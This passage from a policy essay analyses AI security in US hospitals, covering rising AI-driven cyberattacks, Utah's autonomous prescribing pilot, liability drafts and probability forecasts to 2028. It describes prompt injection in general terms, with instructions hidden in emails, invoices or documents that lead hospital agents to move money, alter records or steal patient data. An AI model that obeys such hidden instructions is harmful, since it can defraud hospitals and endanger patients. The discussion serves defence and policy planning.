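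Even with a clear rule, the switch to chips took years. The Kansas City Fed's *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* reports that chips handled almost none of the in-person payments on US prepaid debit cards in 2015 and 60% in 2022. In western Europe, they handled almost all in-person card payments by then. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) note that fraud rates rose over the same period for remote payments, such as online purchases, where chips could not help. Chips had probably pushed some of that fraud out of shops. Similarly, a hospital that protects its chatbot's text box may find attackers hiding instructions in documents instead.

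Card companies acted sooner than hospitals mainly because they could count the losses and assign them. Each fraud appears as a sum of money on somebody's statement, and the card network's contracts determine who pays, so no trial is needed. When a patient dies during a ransomware attack, nobody's accounts record the death as a cost of poor security. Hospitals also have no equivalent of a card network, which can set terms for both sides of a transaction.

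A similar rule for AI would be hard to write for robustness, which is a matter of degree, unlike whether a shop has a chip terminal. It would be easier to write for containment, because anyone can check whether an agent can change a supplier's bank details without a person's approval. A contract could make the vendor pay for the resulting fraud if its product had no approval step, and make the hospital pay if the hospital had switched that step off.

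### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven cyberattacks since September 2026. Many of the attackers use software that security professionals built to test their own defences, such as a framework called Artex. It searches quickly and thoroughly, learns from its failures and costs little to run, so within minutes it can find a forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

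The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, dates such campaigns to at least October and says they have hit several critical sectors around the world. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks using automated AI tools. Words like "marked" and "numerous" don't show how large the rise is, but the two governments' descriptions agree.

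Most of these attacks use AI against ordinary IT systems and don't manipulate the victim's own AI. The NCSC found that they exploit no new weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Raff and colleagues expected attackers to turn to AI models once ordinary security had improved enough to make the model the easiest way in, but in late 2026 forgotten passwords still seem to be an easier way in.

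The rise in attacks can both raise and lower what a hospital spends on defending its AI. Managers may approve more money because security has become more urgent. But a hospital with one security specialist will probably have that person close old accounts and update servers before testing a chatbot, and this is likely to be the right order. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment, most of which will go to ordinary security.

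The FBI devotes one paragraph to prompt injection, warning that attackers can hide instructions in emails, invoices or customer requests. It advises that any system reading such material should be unable to make payments, modify records or change settings without human approval. The waiting-list assistant in the earlier examples would meet this standard only if a person approved each change. The FBI describes what attackers can do, which is weaker evidence than a record of hospitals attacked this way.

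NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient. If criminals still want money, the AI systems most at risk will be those that can move it or access records worth selling.

### AI that treats patients

Hospitals and health companies are giving AI more authority. Utah's pilot with Nolla Health, which began in autumn 2026, lets an AI start acne treatment for adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In a second stage covering 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions each day. After that, doctors review a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

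Because Nolla's treatments are low-risk, a year without incidents in its pilot would show that acne creams are safe to prescribe this way, but would reveal little about an AI that prescribes blood thinners. Nolla's main published evidence is that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, which measures accuracy, not resistance to attack. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that Utah's three newest pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

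Utah has also drafted a law for its 2027 session (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026). If an AI acts before a clinician reviews its output, anyone who controls it would be open to malpractice claims as if they were a healthcare provider, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. Those in control would include the developer and anyone able to configure the system or switch it off, so a hospital could easily qualify.

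The draft also counts human review only if someone checks every output before the patient receives it. Nolla's later stages would therefore count as autonomous and could run only under a special agreement with the state. Hospitals would have to answer six questions in writing about every AI tool, such as which version is running, who may act on its output and who hears about failures, but none about whether anyone has tried to attack it.

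Federal policy is moving the other way. From 28 December 2026, certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform. A draft bill from Senator Cassidy would have Medicare run a trial of paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own, which would give hospitals a financial reason to use more of it.

### Six forecasts to the end of 2028

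The probabilities below are the author's judgement and don't come from a statistical model. They concern the United States.

There is a 70% chance that fewer than a quarter of hospital organisations will test their own AI against attack during 2028. Each hospital group or independent hospital counts as one organisation. Tests by its own staff, by testers it hires or with automated tools it runs all count, but the vendor's tests do not. In the HIMSS survey from late 2024, only 31% of respondents' organisations monitored how staff used AI, which is much easier than attacking it. The forecast is most likely to be wrong if security companies add cheap automated tests to products that hospitals already buy. A random survey of at least 300 organisations, run by somebody who does not sell testing, would settle the forecast unless the result fell between 20% and 30%, since the margin of error with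 300 answers is about five percentage points.

*There is an 80% chance that better models will do more to reduce successful attacks than anything vendors and hospitals add.* Developers have the expertise, and one improvement reaches every customer. Researchers could test this by comparing the late 2026 and late 2028 versions of ten hospital AI products. For each, they would attack the old product running the new model and the new product running the old model. The forecast is right if the new model reduces successful attacks by more than the new product does in at least six of the ten. The test requires developers to keep their old models available, which they don't always do. It also measures how often the model misbehaves, so it would miss limits that reduce the damage afterwards, most of which could still come from hospitals and vendors.

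*There is a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, a rule on jailbreaks or prompt injection will reach vendors before hospitals.* Final FDA guidance asking makers of AI medical devices to test for either attack would count as a rule for vendors, since manufacturers treat such guidance as nearly compulsory. For hospitals, a federal rule requiring them to run such tests on their AI would count. Vendors are more likely to get a rule first because the FDA already reviews their submissions and has asked for views on generative AI, whereas no federal agency inspects hospitals' chatbots. There is about a 4% chance that hospitals get a rule first, and a 36% chance that neither gets one in that time. The chance of neither is substantial because the FDA's draft guidance was already almost two years old in late 2026.

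*Independent rural hospitals will be less than half as likely as large hospital groups to have results from an adversarial test of any AI they use: 75%.* A large group has at least ten hospitals, and the tester can be anyone independent of the vendor. The survey of hospital testing could include this question if it sampled enough rural hospitals. Bettelheim reports that states are using federal rural health money to deploy more AI, and that some, including Utah and Missouri, are also paying for risk management and security training. Many rural hospitals will probably get the AI before they have anyone who can supervise it. Their models should be about as robust as everyone else's, but the hospitals may be worse at limiting what those models can access.

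*There is a 50% chance that somebody will steal patient records by prompt injection and the public will find out.* The forecast is right if a US hospital, vendor, regulator or court attributes a theft affecting at least 500 patients to instructions hidden in material that an AI read. Breaches of that size appear on a public federal list. More than a quarter of health organisations already had agents in production in 2026, and stolen records are worth money, so thieves have a motive that most jailbreakers lack. The probability is no higher because ordinary break-ins still work well and hospitals often don't explain how a thief got in.

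*There is a 20% chance that a widely reported attack on a clinical AI will injure a patient who had no part in it.* The forecast counts an injury only if a hospital, regulator or court concludes that deliberate manipulation contributed to it and at least two national news organisations report it. The chance that an attack injures such a patient at all is higher, because the injury could easily happen without anybody tracing it to the attack.

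### What would follow an injury

If a reported injury happened before July 2028, there is a 90% chance that the hospital or vendor would switch off or restrict the product within a month. Public statements would show whether they had done so. Gordon and colleagues found that companies raise their security spending quickly after a major breach, and restricting one chatbot is cheaper than raising security spending.

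Other hospitals would probably react much less. The attack on Change Healthcare disrupted payments across the US health system without clearly raising security budgets. There is perhaps a 25% chance that a federal agency or Congress would adopt a new binding rule on attacks against hospital AI by the end of 2028. An injury to a patient the public can identify could move Congress faster than a billing failure did, but federal rules usually take longer than the few months available.

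Lawsuits could also make doctors less willing to overrule an AI. Nonalgorithmic describes a study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the story, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. Doctors who know this have a reason to follow the AI even when they disagree with it, which makes them less useful as a defence against a manipulated AI. An injury caused by following a manipulated AI might instead teach them to rely on their own judgement when they disagree.

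### How a mandate or an insurer requirement would change the forecasts

These forecasts depend partly on whether the law or insurers require hospital AI to be tested against attack. By the start of 2028, there is about a 10% chance of a US market-entry mandate, meaning a law that requires vendors to show adversarial test results before selling most kinds of hospital AI, including administrative agents. There is about a 20% chance that there is no mandate but most cyber insurers require hospitals to test their AI. That leaves a 70% chance of neither. The overall figures below are averages weighted by these chances and rounded to the nearest five points.

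| Forecast for the end of 2028 | Overall | With a mandate | With an insurer requirement | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a quarter of hospital organisations test their own AI | 70% | 75% | 35% | 80% |
| Better models do most to reduce successful attacks | 80% | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| A rule reaches vendors before hospitals | 60% | 95% | 60% | 55% |
| Rural hospitals are less than half as likely to have test results | 75% | 45% | 75% | 80% |
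| A publicly known theft of records by prompt injection | 50% | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| A widely reported injury to an uninvolved patient | 20% | 15% | 20% | 20% |

Hospitals would be most likely to test their AI products if insurers required it, because losing cover would cause a hospital immediate problems. As with payment cards, a contract would decide who pays, without anyone having to wait for a court. But small hospitals might struggle to afford the tests, so they would probably still lag behind large groups, and some might lose their cover. Insurers could avoid this by accepting a single independent test of a product as valid for all the hospitals that use it.

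A mandate would help small hospitals more, because the vendor would produce one set of test results and give it to every buyer. It would not make hospitals do much testing themselves, and it might even lead them to think they don't need to.

Neither would change the chance of theft or injury much by the end of 2028. Many products would already be in use when the requirement began, and attackers need only one hospital that has given an agent too much access.

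### The case for a more optimistic forecast

An optimist could expect the problem to shrink even if few hospitals test their AI. The best models are already hard to jailbreak, and developers have strong reasons to keep improving them. AI can also speed up defence. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux project, which maintains a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in a month. Attackers' automated tools began as tools for defenders, so a vendor could use them to run thousands of attacks on its own chatbot overnight. If developers and vendors do all this work, a hospital that spends nothing on testing may be making a sensible choice.

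Much of the optimist's argument is right, which is why the forecasts include an 80% chance that better models will do more than anything else to reduce successful attacks. The optimist will probably be right about chatbots that only answer questions.

The argument is weaker for agents, because hospitals can increase the damage from each successful attack faster than developers reduce the attack success rate. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on a hospital's AI, 2% succeed and each success costs $5,000. The expected annual loss is $100,000. By 2028, a better model might cut the success rate to 0.5%, but the hospital might also have given it access to payments and records, so that each success costs $50,000. The expected annual loss would then be $250,000. If automated tools also made attempts ten times as common, it would be $2.5 million.

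A hospital could cut that last figure to $125,000 by requiring a person to approve risky actions, if this stopped 95% of the harm. The developer can't make that decision for the hospital. Hospitals that rely on the same model are also exposed to the same failures until the developer responds. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

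The optimist's case would be much stronger if skilled attackers, with time to adapt to each defence, succeeded with fewer than one in 10,000 hidden instructions against the agents hospitals use. At that rate, 10,000 attempts a year would produce about one success, costing the hospital in the example an expected $50,000 or so a year even without human approval. Prompt injection would then be a minor expense for most hospitals, though one success against an agent with access to every record could still be a disaster.
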